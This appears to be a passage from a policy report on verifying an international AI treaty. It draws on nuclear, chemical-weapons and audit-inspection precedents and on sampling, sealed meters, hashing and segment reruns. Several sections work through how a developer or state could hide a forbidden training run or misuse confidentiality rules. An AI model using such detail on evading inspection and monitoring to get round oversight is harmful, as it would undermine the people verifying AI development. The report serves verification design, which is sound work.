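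Two international bodies inspect European nuclear plants. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, plant operators report their nuclear material to the European Commission, which sends inspectors. The Commission forwards these reports to the IAEA, which also sends inspectors. Since 1992 the two bodies have shared cameras, seals and measuring instruments and tried to avoid duplicating each other's work, but each still draws its own conclusions.

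The IAEA and Euratom duplicate some work because of an old dispute over trust. While governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom inspections would amount to Western allies inspecting themselves. West Germany worried that IAEA inspectors would spy on its nuclear industry. Under a compromise signed in 1973, the IAEA uses Euratom's work but keeps the right to verify it independently. An AI treaty could well lead to a similar bargain.

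Euratom isn't quite a national authority, since the European Commission can send a Spanish inspector to a German nuclear plant. Brazil and Argentina went further in 1991 and created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, with the IAEA checking as well. Both arrangements developed between neighbours who wanted closer relations. The United States and China seem unlikely to agree to a joint AI inspectorate on that model soon, although a group of European states might.

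### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

The most relevant precedent between the United States and China concerns company accounts. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. The PCAOB picks a finished audit and reads the auditor's working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. An inspecting body that audited a national authority would check the authority's work in much the same way.

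For years China refused to give US inspectors full access to audit papers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) reports that Chinese rules from 2009 restricted access on national security grounds, and that a pilot inspection programme in 2016 soon reached an impasse. Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers before US inspectors could see them, according to a PCAOB report quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*. By then, the PCAOB had reached agreements with more than 20 other foreign authorities, in some cases despite similar legal requirements.

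China had also wanted its own authorities to carry out most of the on-site inspections and foreign regulators to rely on the results, an arrangement that amounts to parallel national checks. Draft amendments China published in April 2022 removed this requirement, as Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* notes.

The pressure came from a 2020 American law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, were at risk. In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry, and it tested the agreement that autumn. The PCAOB (2022) says it required its own choice of firms and audits, complete working papers, and direct access to the people who had done the work.

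More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers Hong Kong. They deliberately chose audits of the kinds that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. They started with five audits and added three as the firms disclosed more about their work. The PCAOB also asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, to see whether the Chinese authorities would meet both deadlines, and they did.

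This was an escorted inspection in which the national authority, the Chinese regulator, delivered the documents and its officials took part in interviews. The agreement made personal and other restricted data "view only", meaning inspectors could read it but not take it away. The American side reported that China had redacted nothing, while the Chinese regulator mentioned that it had "tweaked" some personal data, according to Orrick (2022). Both accounts could be true if the inspectors read the originals and took home altered copies. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the US authorities did not publish the agreement, reportedly at China's request.

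In an AI inspection, view-only access would protect customer records much better than it would protect a training recipe, because an inspector would forget most of the records by the end of the day.

The PCAOB's inspections found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PricewaterhouseCoopers Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but it doesn't prove that the company's accounts were false. The PCAOB considered the results consistent with other first inspections around the world. In November 2023 it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. If China had controlled what the inspectors saw, it would probably have arranged a better result. The findings also count against relying on parallel checks, because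 these auditors had worked for years without an American inspector reviewing their work.

The arrangement was still working in late 2026, despite suspicions about China's compliance. In February the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether its access was "robust" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, described suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China and watched inspectors at work in Shanghai (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). It was the first such visit by a head of the board. The US side repeated that it would not lower its standards,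 and Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) described continued full access as the key to cooperation.

Four years of access between these two governments is encouraging, but AI negotiators shouldn't expect to repeat it easily. China agreed under the threat that its companies would lose access to American investors, and an AI treaty may have no penalty as severe or as easy to apply. Some sensitive companies could also avoid inspection by delisting. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned enterprises, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced plans to leave the New York Stock Exchange. An AI treaty would achieve little if developers could avoid inspection that easily.

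The agreement also depends on the institutions that signed it. When House Republicans proposed folding the PCAOB into another agency in 2025, the PCAOB's chair warned that the government would have to renegotiate access, which could take years (MLex, *PCAOB's Williams warns US House bill jeopardizes SEC agreements with China*, 2025). The American agencies responsible for AI change often, so a treaty should state who takes over their duties.

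### Certifying a country instead of its companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a form of audited national inspection in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would certify jurisdictions whose rules and enforcement met an agreed standard. Companies would deal only with their own regulator. To give jurisdictions a reason to seek certification, member states would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

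The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities instead of airlines. The United States also assesses other countries' authorities. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's authority fell short of the international standard, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until September 2023, no matter how safe an individual airline was. A penalty like that gives every company in the country a reason to want a competent regulator.

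Certifying national regulators would help protect trade secrets because the auditors would mostly look at laws, budgets, staff and case files, and would need company data only to check whether the regulator had handled a case properly. But a generally good regulator can still protect one favoured company, and a certificate for a whole country reveals little about any single training run. Governments' incentives also differ from those in aviation, because a government wants its own aircraft not to crash but might gain from a secret AI project. Other states also probably wouldn't withdraw certification from the United States or China and stop buying from them.

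In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assumes that a binding, enforceable agreement is probably out of reach for now. Sheehan calls the alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would meet to share information on emerging threats and on how to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

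Sharing methods of testing for an AI ability could help a developer build that ability. Sheehan would accept exchanges that improve safety much more than capability, such as sharing a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Where sharing technical details is too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

Sheehan doesn't expect either side to believe the other's promises, but hopes that officials who talk at length will learn whether their counterparts understand a risk and have worked seriously on it. That seems plausible, and it might calm fears that the other side has no safeguards at all. The talks cannot show that a particular company kept to a limit, however. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that the approach may not be enough. This option is the least threatening to companies, because governments can share testing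 methods without sharing anything they learned inside a particular firm.

### Checking the national authority's work

States that need more assurance could let the national authority do most of the inspecting and check its work unpredictably. One method is the random joint visit, in which the international inspecting body joins the authority's inspectors at sites chosen by lot. Suppose a country has 40 declared data centres and the body visits eight of them each year. If the authority is covering up a violation at one site, the body has only a 20% chance of visiting it that year. With three such sites, its chance of visiting at least one is about 50%. These are poor odds when a training run may last only a few months. But very few sites can host the largest runs, so the body could join every inspection at those and draw lots for the rest.

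Rechecking random samples of the authority's work is more powerful. In the fictional case, the smallest forbidden run would have used 5.75% of the chip-hours available outside the declared run. Say the national authority goes through all the logs and reports that every job was innocent. The inspecting body then picks chip-hours at random and has someone examine what each chip was really doing. Each pick misses the forbidden run with a probability of 94.25%, so the probability that 50 picks all miss it is

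0.9425^50 ≈ 0.05.

Fifty picks would therefore have a 95% chance of landing on the hidden run at least once. If a skilled cheat could disguise the work well enough to fool half the rechecks, the body would need about 100 picks for the same chance of detecting it. Rechecking either number of picks would expose only a tiny part of what the provider's customers did.

The calculation holds only if nobody can rewrite the logs after learning which entries the inspectors picked. The provider can show that it hasn't rewritten them by handing over a hash of the full logs before the draw. The logs must also be complete, or a cheat could record the chips as idle while they were training a model.

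A sealed power meter would help to expose that trick. The inspecting body would install the meter with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, so it wouldn't have to rely on the national authority's readings. The host would have reason to worry that the meter records more than power, and the inspectors would have reason to worry that the host has altered it. Engineers could therefore build several identical meters and let each side take apart one chosen at random before the inspectors install another. The meter could also send its readings unencrypted with a digital signature, a code that reveals any alteration. The host could then read everything the meter sends but couldn't change it unnoticed.

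These remedies work best together. Shih and colleagues likewise treat oversight, technical proof and infrastructure as complementary bases for verification. Joint visits and sealed meters can begin with fairly ordinary equipment, but the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose for confidential computations would take longer to build.

### When the company fears its own government

A national authority can shield a company's secrets from foreign inspectors, but it gives domestic officials access to them, and those officials may have their own uses for them. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which American developers give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, for a classified evaluation of their cyber capabilities. Asia Society expects the National Security Agency to insist on a major role. That agency both defends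 American networks and attacks foreign ones, so a developer that shows it a model's ability to find software flaws cannot assume the agency will only evaluate that ability and not use it. Many people in the industry are uncomfortable with the classified process.

Other government departments might want the records for a tax or antitrust case, or for negotiating the price of a government contract. A state with a stake in a competing firm could pass an inspected company's methods to that firm. Even an honest regulator can help a rival by accident. In the Monsanto case, the company objected to the Environmental Protection Agency publishing its pesticide data and to the agency using the data when it considered other companies' applications.

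A company in dispute with its government may also fear that an inspection will serve some purpose besides the treaty. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in dispute with parts of the administration. On the other hand, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. The two also developed safeguards together and are sharing the method with other developers. A company may welcome such sharing if it has agreed to it, but resent it otherwise.

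A cloud provider with data centres abroad may worry more about escorts from the host country's national authority than about the international inspectors, because the escorts work for a foreign government.

Tanzman and Kellman suggest protections that would carry over from chemical inspections to AI: uniform marking of confidential business information, rules for handling it, training for officials, and penalties for disclosing it. An AI law would also have to forbid using the information for any purpose except the treaty, including by other departments, and say whether the state compensates a company after a leak. An intelligence agency probably has the most secure computers but would also be the most tempted to use the information for other purposes. A civilian office like CAISI would worry companies less, but it would need better security and the legal power to demand access.

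A company may sometimes be safer if its own government sees less than the international inspectors do. A government escort doesn't need to read customer logs to make sure that an inspector reads only the agreed ones. The treaty could let the escort watch from a distance, or have a company employee operate the screen.

### A rule for choosing

The choice should depend on whether the states accept each other's regulators, how useful each piece of evidence would be to a competitor, and how easily an inspector could memorise it.

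| Type of evidence | States that accept each other's regulators | States that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals little: chip counts, hashes, total power use | Parallel national checks | Direct or escorted inspection |
| Valuable but bulky: weights, training data, full logs | Audited national inspection | National inspection with random rechecks, or escorted inspection with no copies |
| Valuable and easy to remember: methods, utilisation | Audited national inspection; auditors see only conclusions | Machine checks or a very small vetted team; otherwise a different treaty rule |

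Suppose the fictional developer's country and the treaty's other leading member trust each other very little. International inspectors, with escorts, would count the 100,000 chips themselves. They would also observe the test of the model and take away the result and the hash of the weights. The national authority would review the logs of the other customers' 50,000 chips, and the inspecting body would recheck 50 to 100 random chip-hours on site.

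The hard part is protecting the utilisation figure. Nobody needs to see it if the treaty's limit is 5 × 10^26 operations, because the developer couldn't reach that even at full utilisation. But under a limit of 2 × 10^26, the developer has to prove that utilisation stayed below 46%. Its own government could read the exact figure, but the rival wouldn't accept that government's word. A trusted machine might do the calculation and report only whether the developer stayed under the limit. Without one, an inspector has to see that the actual figure is 40%, and will still know it after the inspection.

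The developer could avoid this by using no more than about 23,000 chips for the 100 days, which would stay within the limit even at full speed. At 40% utilisation, though, those chips would perform only 8 × 10^25 operations, less than half of what the developer had planned.

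## Setting the rules for a site visit

In the fictional case, the treaty's members have agreed on who inspects but have not yet decided what happens when a developer refuses to show an inspector a screen. States wrote rules for such refusals at chemical plants and nuclear sites decades ago, and an AI treaty could borrow many of them.

### Minimum information and managed access

The basic rule of the CWC's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) is that the OPCW may require only the minimum information necessary to do its job in a timely and efficient way. Inspectors may request only what their mandate requires, may not record unrelated things they happen to see, and must take as little confidential information as possible away from the site.

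Under the rule, a company has to give the minimum needed to check compliance, which may be more than it would like. A state may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect secrets, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. If protecting a plant's recipe would leave the inspectors' question unanswered, the company has to find another way to answer it.

Under managed access, the host may cover, switch off or withhold sensitive items, but must answer the inspectors' question by other means. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies its fullest version of managed access to challenge inspections, which a member that suspects a violation can demand anywhere on another member's territory. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspectors and the host negotiate how much access to give to each place. A host that gives less than full access must make every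 reasonable effort to offer "alternative means" of resolving the suspicion. It must also try to show that anything it covered is unrelated to the suspected violation.

The IAEA gained its rules for managed access after a serious inspection failure in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme there that annual visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* recounts. In 1997 the agency's members adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that opens more places to inspectors. Article 7, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), lets a state request managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, among other things. The arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing the work needed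 to give credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear material or activity is present.

Article 5 of the protocol requires a state to let inspectors in everywhere on a nuclear site, though the state can manage what they see. At some other locations, such as a research laboratory that handles no nuclear material, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency "without delay, through other means." An AI treaty could likewise require large data centres to be always open to inspectors, and research offices to be open unless the developer offers an adequate substitute.

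*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in August 2026, argues for the opposite approach. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would walk around each other's leading AI companies and have read-only access to code, work logs, internal messages and records of chip use. It argues that the companies would lose little because states can already steal most of these secrets through hackers and bribed employees. Broad access would also let inspectors notice violations that nobody had thought to ask about, and it needs no new technology.

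This plan is reasonable for an emergency but a weak basis for a routine treaty. A spy may get an incomplete or outdated copy, while an inspector with read-only access sees the current one every morning. The harm from a leak also depends on what the treaty forbids. A stolen training recipe is less useful if nobody may train a larger model, but if development continues, the recipient can use it at once. Daley (2026) points out more generally in *Proving the Negative* that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while every limit on exposure leaves some uncertainty.

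### The right to enter

A treaty binds states, so each member needs a domestic law that lets inspectors enter company sites. Negotiators first have to choose who can order a visit. Routine visits to declared sites can follow a schedule or a random draw, but a visit based on suspicion requires someone to make an accusation, and governments have been reluctant to do that. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such rights tend to go unused when a great power backs the violator, so they want anomalies to trigger inspections automatically.

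*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a different weakness. Its Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it.

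The same draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. A quota reassures companies, but a country that is cheating can wait until the other side has used up its inspections. Disputes over quotas have also blocked agreements. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

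In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. But they can get one without evidence against the company if they show that they chose it under a neutral plan. The Court has waived the warrant requirement for only a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, and negotiators of an AI treaty shouldn't assume that it would do the same for data centres.

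Congress followed this pattern for chemical inspections. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the government first asks for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant by showing that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

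Random selection helps protect secrets and makes a warrant easier to get. A warrant for a challenge inspection is harder to get, because the accusing state may have learned of the violation from a spy and may not want to explain that to an American judge. The CWC requires a host to give the greatest access that its constitution permits and to offer alternatives to any access it withholds. Scher suggests instead that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants, though an American court would probably still want to decide for itself.

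The American statute also contains provisions that an AI law should not copy without thought. It lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no right to refuse a challenge inspection. It also excludes financial, pricing, personnel and research data from inspection unless the convention requires otherwise. Excluding research data suits a chemical plant but would remove most of the evidence in an AI laboratory. A better provision requires an FBI agent to accompany the inspectors and bars staff of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies from doing so, which lets a company admit treaty inspectors without also admitting its other regulators.

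### Export rules and state secrets

An inspector who has a right of entry can still cause a company to break other laws by looking at its technology. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it. Letting the person inspect an item counts as a release if the inspection reveals the technology. The regulations treat this "deemed export" as an export to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a company that lets a Chinese inspector read controlled code in California is treated as having exported it to China.

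Whether the company needs a licence depends on the item and the country, and the list of controlled items changes. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would have covered the fictional model. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule. The regulations already have an exception for IAEA safeguards and OPCW inspections, and Congress or the department could create another for an AI inspectorate. Without one, the company could need a lawyer to review each of an inspector's questions before answering.

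The choice of inspectors can reduce the risk to trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused state from a challenge inspection team. An AI treaty with the same rule would avoid disclosing secrets directly to the rival state, but it would also exclude most of the people who know how to inspect a frontier developer.

Chinese law has similar obstacles. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent authorities. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. It isn't clear whether an international inspectorate would count as such a body. The article requires the authorities to handle requests in accordance with China's treaties, so an AI treaty could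 provide the legal basis for approval.

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, is harder to work around. State secrets can include scientific, technological and economic matters, and an organisation must follow special procedures before showing them to foreigners. After joining a treaty, the Chinese government could therefore classify part of a laboratory's work and withdraw it from inspection. The American President's power to refuse inspections has much the same effect.

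Negotiators can choose between approval for each request and standing approval for agreed kinds of evidence. Governments will prefer to approve each request because this lets them stop a mistake, but it also gives them time to prepare a false answer. Standing approval for chip counts, hashes and selected log fields, with separate approval for anything else, seems a fair compromise. Each member should have the standing approval in place before the first visit.

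### Site agreements and notice

The CWC and the IAEA both settle many details of an inspection before anyone travels. A CWC facility agreement specifies which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, what instruments they may use and where on site confidential material is kept. The IAEA's equivalent is a Facility Attachment. According to IAEA guidance, the agency and the state negotiate it from a questionnaire about the building's design, which the state must complete at least 180 days before construction of a new plant starts. Inspectors can then visit during construction to check that the plant has no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest the same check for data centres.

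A detailed agreement prevents arguments when inspectors arrive and gives the developer time to prepare safe ways of showing its evidence. But a cheat can also learn from it exactly where nobody will look. The agreement should therefore specify how inspectors may examine a sensitive room, not exempt the room. It would also need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the CWC's protocols of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

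A reluctant host can also delay by drawing out the negotiation of an agreement. The Additional Protocol therefore sets a 90-day limit for the detailed arrangements and lets the IAEA inspect in the meantime. The state may use managed access during that time, so neither side gains much by stalling.

Notice periods vary widely. In a CWC challenge inspection, the host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let the team in, for a total of five days. The draft AI treaty would require access within 24 hours of the council's decision. The IAEA gives 24 hours' notice for most visits under the Additional Protocol. If its inspectors are already on a site, they can ask to enter another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency can also carry out some routine inspections without notice.

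How much notice is safe depends on how quickly the evidence could disappear. Nobody can remove 50,000 chips from a building in a day without attracting attention, so five days' notice would do little harm to a chip count. But an engineer could transfer the fictional model's 2 terabytes of weights off-site over a 10-gigabit line in about 27 minutes, or delete them faster, so even the IAEA's two hours' notice would be too long.

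Inspectors could have the developer deposit hashes of its logs and saved weights every day, rather than giving less and less notice of visits. They could then detect any later change to those files, so the company could have a day or two to clear its desks and find the right staff. Missing files would still be a problem, but inspectors would know which ones to ask about.

### Inside the building

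Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) begin with a briefing of at most three hours, in which the plant's staff explain the layout, the work and the safety rules. The host may also point out what it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. An AI developer that identifies its sensitive rooms in the briefing can agree on protections for them calmly, but it also tells the inspectors where its most valuable secrets are. It would usually do better to identify broad areas in the site agreement and give details only when the inspectors' route requires them.

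The developer could rename its projects for the visit. Names such as "long-context pretraining" reveal research plans, so inspectors would instead see a code such as "Project 17" in the logs, on the doors and in interviews. Each code has to refer to the same project throughout the visit, or the inspectors cannot connect an engineer's answer with a job in the logs. The escort could hold the list matching codes to real names in a sealed envelope, to prevent the developer from switching codes halfway.

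The inspectors then write a plan, which under the CWC should begin with the least intrusive methods. They must choose between a fixed route and a random one. With a fixed route, the developer knows what to cover and can keep its research staff out of the way. Random selection is better at catching cheats and reveals less of the building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. If the fictional building has 1,400 racks and someone has tampered with 5% of them, inspectors who open 60 racks, about 4% of the total, have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with.

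Most of the CWC's protective measures have an equivalent in an AI company, though each could also hide a violation:

| CWC measure | Equivalent in a laboratory or data centre | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers | Wipe whiteboards and clear desks along the route | Plans for a forbidden run |
| Cover sensitive equipment | Cover cabling, leaving the chips' serial numbers visible | Undeclared connections between chips |
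| Log off computers | Blank every screen except one terminal, operated by an employee | Jobs recorded in another system |
| Test samples only for banned chemicals | Show only agreed log fields, such as chip, job code, start and end | A job with a false code |
| Let inspectors choose buildings at random | Draw racks and log intervals by lot | A violation too small for the sample |
| Admit only individual inspectors | Let one inspector into a sensitive room | Anything that inspector misses |

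Blanking screens requires the most care. Inspectors can learn much of what they need at a chemical plant from tanks, pipes and samples, but most of the evidence at an AI company is on its computers. Inspectors could verify very little if every screen were blank, so the single working terminal is essential. An employee should operate it, in keeping with the CWC's general rule that inspectors never operate a facility themselves but ask the staff to do so.

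Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) inspectors may question any member of staff in the presence of a government representative. The host can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the inspectors put the question in writing, and they may note any refusal in their report. This procedure discourages questions asked out of mere curiosity, because the inspector has to explain why the answer matters.

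An escort at an interview may frighten an employee who knows about a violation. Interviewing employees alone would encourage them to speak frankly, but it would also let an inspector ask about the company's methods without being observed. One option is to have a government escort in the room but no company manager, and to provide a separate confidential channel for whistleblowers. This would help if the company is cheating alone, but not if the government is helping it.

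### Copies, departure and the signed record

Inspectors who can copy a log can examine it later, ask a colleague for a second opinion and produce it in a dispute. If they can only read it, the company's risk is much smaller, but settling a disagreement may depend on one person's memory. The CWC offers several compromises. The host's staff take the photographs that inspectors ask for, and each side keeps a copy. Documents needed only for inspecting that site can stay there, locked up. In the fictional case, the inspecting body could leave the selected log entries in a safe that needs both sides' keys, and take away only a hash for checking the entries in a dispute.

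American law is stricter about chemical samples and bars sending any of them to a laboratory outside the United States. A similar rule for logs would be tolerable only if inspectors could do all their analysis on site.

The exit check has to cover both the building and the visitors. During a challenge inspection, CWC inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site because they could be removing evidence. Inspectors at a data centre would also need to monitor outgoing network traffic, but they could record its volume without reading its contents.

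Searching the inspectors is more delicate because the CWC gives their papers the same protection as a diplomat's. A host may check their equipment on arrival and reject anything that doesn't match the approved description, but it cannot read their notebooks on the way out. This would be a large gap in an AI inspection, since a training recipe fits in a notebook. Controlling what inspectors carry in would be simpler. They could leave their phones, watches and other personal devices outside and take notes only on numbered paper or on a machine without a network connection. Both sides would review the notes before deciding what leaves. Inspectors could still remember what they saw, so limits on the inspectors themselves would also be needed.

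Within 24 hours of finishing, CWC inspectors give the host their preliminary findings and a list of everything they intend to take away. The host's representative countersigns to acknowledge the document, without necessarily agreeing with it. The inspectors' final report follows within ten days and describes how well the host cooperated. In an AI inspection, the inspectors should also record each refused request, the reason for the refusal, the substitute offered and whether the substitute answered their question. Otherwise a developer could refuse the same request every year to a new team that doesn't know about the earlier refusals.

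### Hosts that hide and inspectors who fish

Confidentiality rules can fail by letting a host country hide things from inspectors or by letting a foreign government use the inspections to spy, and both happened in Iraq during the 1990s. In September 1991, Iraqi forces held inspectors in a car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give up documents about Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq later tried to restrict access to presidential palaces and other sites it called sensitive. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection effort to intercept Iraqi military communications, as Iraq had suspected.

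A host that uses secrecy to hide a violation may refuse access only after the random draw, when it knows what the inspectors have picked. It may decline to offer a substitute, or offer one that takes weeks. Other warning signs are logs with gaps in exactly the selected hours and a list of sensitive rooms that grows after each visit. Any one of these can have an innocent explanation, since a developer might keep its best methods in one room and logging systems often fail. Inspectors should worry more if the host also rejects ways of answering their questions that would reveal no trade secrets.

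An inspector who is trying to learn secrets asks questions whose answers couldn't change the finding. To check the size of a training run, the inspector needs to know whether the chips performed the declared operations, but not why the engineers chose a particular learning rate. Other warning signs are continuing after getting a sufficient answer, rejecting a less revealing substitute without a reason, and asking several companies about the same new technique. Only someone who can compare visits can notice the last pattern, so the inspecting body should keep a list of requests and have someone outside the team review it.

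However, good inspectors sometimes follow a hunch, and a rule that punished every irrelevant question would make them timid. The CWC's written-question procedure is a useful compromise because it lets inspectors continue but requires them to give a reason.

### A refusal to show training code

Suppose the inspectors in the fictional case notice that the traffic between the chips looked different for 200 hours in the middle of the declared run. The 50,000 chips could supply 10 million chip-hours in that time, and a forbidden undeclared run of 10^25 operations would need only about 6.9 million, so one could have been hidden there. The inspectors ask for the training code used during those hours. The developer explains that it had switched to longer passages of text, but refuses to hand over the code because it shows how the developer reached 40% utilisation.

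Under managed access, the developer may refuse to hand over its code, but explaining why isn't enough. The team restates its question as "Did the chips spend those hours on the declared model?" The developer can answer this in several ways without revealing the code. Scher lists two: signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions, and an AI system that reads the code and reports only what matters for compliance. Lawfare also describes cryptographic methods for running an agreed program on private data and proving the result is valid without revealing the data.

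| Substitute | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|
| Interview with the engineers | That they are truthful and knew about every job |
| Signed statements from several employees | The same, though more people would have to lie |
| Hashes of saved weights, deposited during the run | That all the chips were working on that model |
| One inspector reads selected parts of the code | That this code ran on the chips; the inspector also learns some of the methods |
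| AI review of the code | That nobody tricked the reviewing system, and that this code ran on the chips |
| Cryptographic proof of a calculation on the logs | That the logs record everything the chips did |
| Trusted machine reruns random segments | What happened in the other segments |

Rerunning segments gives the strongest evidence here, especially when combined with the deposited hashes. Say the developer saved its weights every half hour. The inspectors pick one half-hour segment at random, and a trusted machine starts from the first saved copy, repeats the training and checks that it arrives at the second. Small rounding differences between chips may prevent an exact match, so the two sides have to agree on a tolerance beforehand. Each segment used 25,000 chip-hours, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips could repeat in about 25 hours.

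To hide the forbidden run, the developer would have needed about 69% of the 200 hours. If it had used all the chips for the secret model during those hours, a randomly chosen segment would have only a 31% chance of containing genuine training. Three segments would all pass with a probability of

0.31^3 ≈ 0.03.

Three days of reruns would therefore catch this kind of cheating about 97% of the time. The developer might instead have divided the chips, leaving 31% of them on the declared model. Every segment would then replay correctly but contain less than a third of the work 50,000 chips should have done. The machine can measure the work in a segment and report only whether it accounts for nearly all of the chips' time.

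The code still has to enter the trusted machine, and the developer may not trust that machine. If no machine is acceptable to both sides, the interviews, signed statements and hashes would make an innocent explanation more likely but couldn't rule out a second run. The inspectors would have to report the question as unresolved. Under the CWC's rules, the head of the organisation would then ask the state for clarification and, if doubts remained, inform the Executive Council.

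A developer that intends to keep its code from inspectors should therefore agree, before it starts training, on a method of rerunning segments, because no one would believe hashes deposited afterwards.

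## Clean teams, protective orders and other limits on inspectors

If the developer in the fictional case gives way and lets one inspector read the code it used during the disputed 200 hours, the inspector will learn how it reached 40% utilisation. Searching the inspector on the way out can't remove that knowledge. Merging companies, courts and governments have all had to let outsiders read a competitor's secrets. They mostly protect the owner by restricting the readers, including what they may tell others and what work they may take afterwards.

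### Clean teams in mergers

Companies that plan to merge often set up a clean team, a small walled-off group that sees the companies' secrets and passes on only agreed conclusions. Each company wants to know what the other is worth, but they remain competitors until the deal closes. Exchanging current prices or customer lists could break American antitrust law, and if the deal collapsed, each would still know the other's secrets.

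Most clean team members are outside lawyers and consultants. 2018 guidance from US Federal Trade Commission staff recommends excluding employees who set prices, make sales or plan strategy for competing products. Companies that need an insider's knowledge sometimes pick someone close to retirement.

If two supermarket chains were merging, the clean team might compare what each pays its suppliers and tell both boards, without naming any supplier or price, that buying together would save 3% to 5%. A lawyer usually reads the report before it goes out, since a careless summary can reveal a price. In *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that two merging health insurers had conspired over prices, partly because they had exchanged averages and left the sensitive detail to outside lawyers.

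If the merger fails, employees on the clean team usually cannot work on competing products for six months to two years. This period is a guess at how long the information will stay useful. Pricing data soon loses its value, but someone who understands why a training method works can keep using that understanding after the method is out of date.

Merging companies also have an advantage over treaty members. If the deal closes, one company owns all the secrets and the limits on sharing them can end. Countries that inspect each other's developers never reach that point.

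### Source code in a lawsuit

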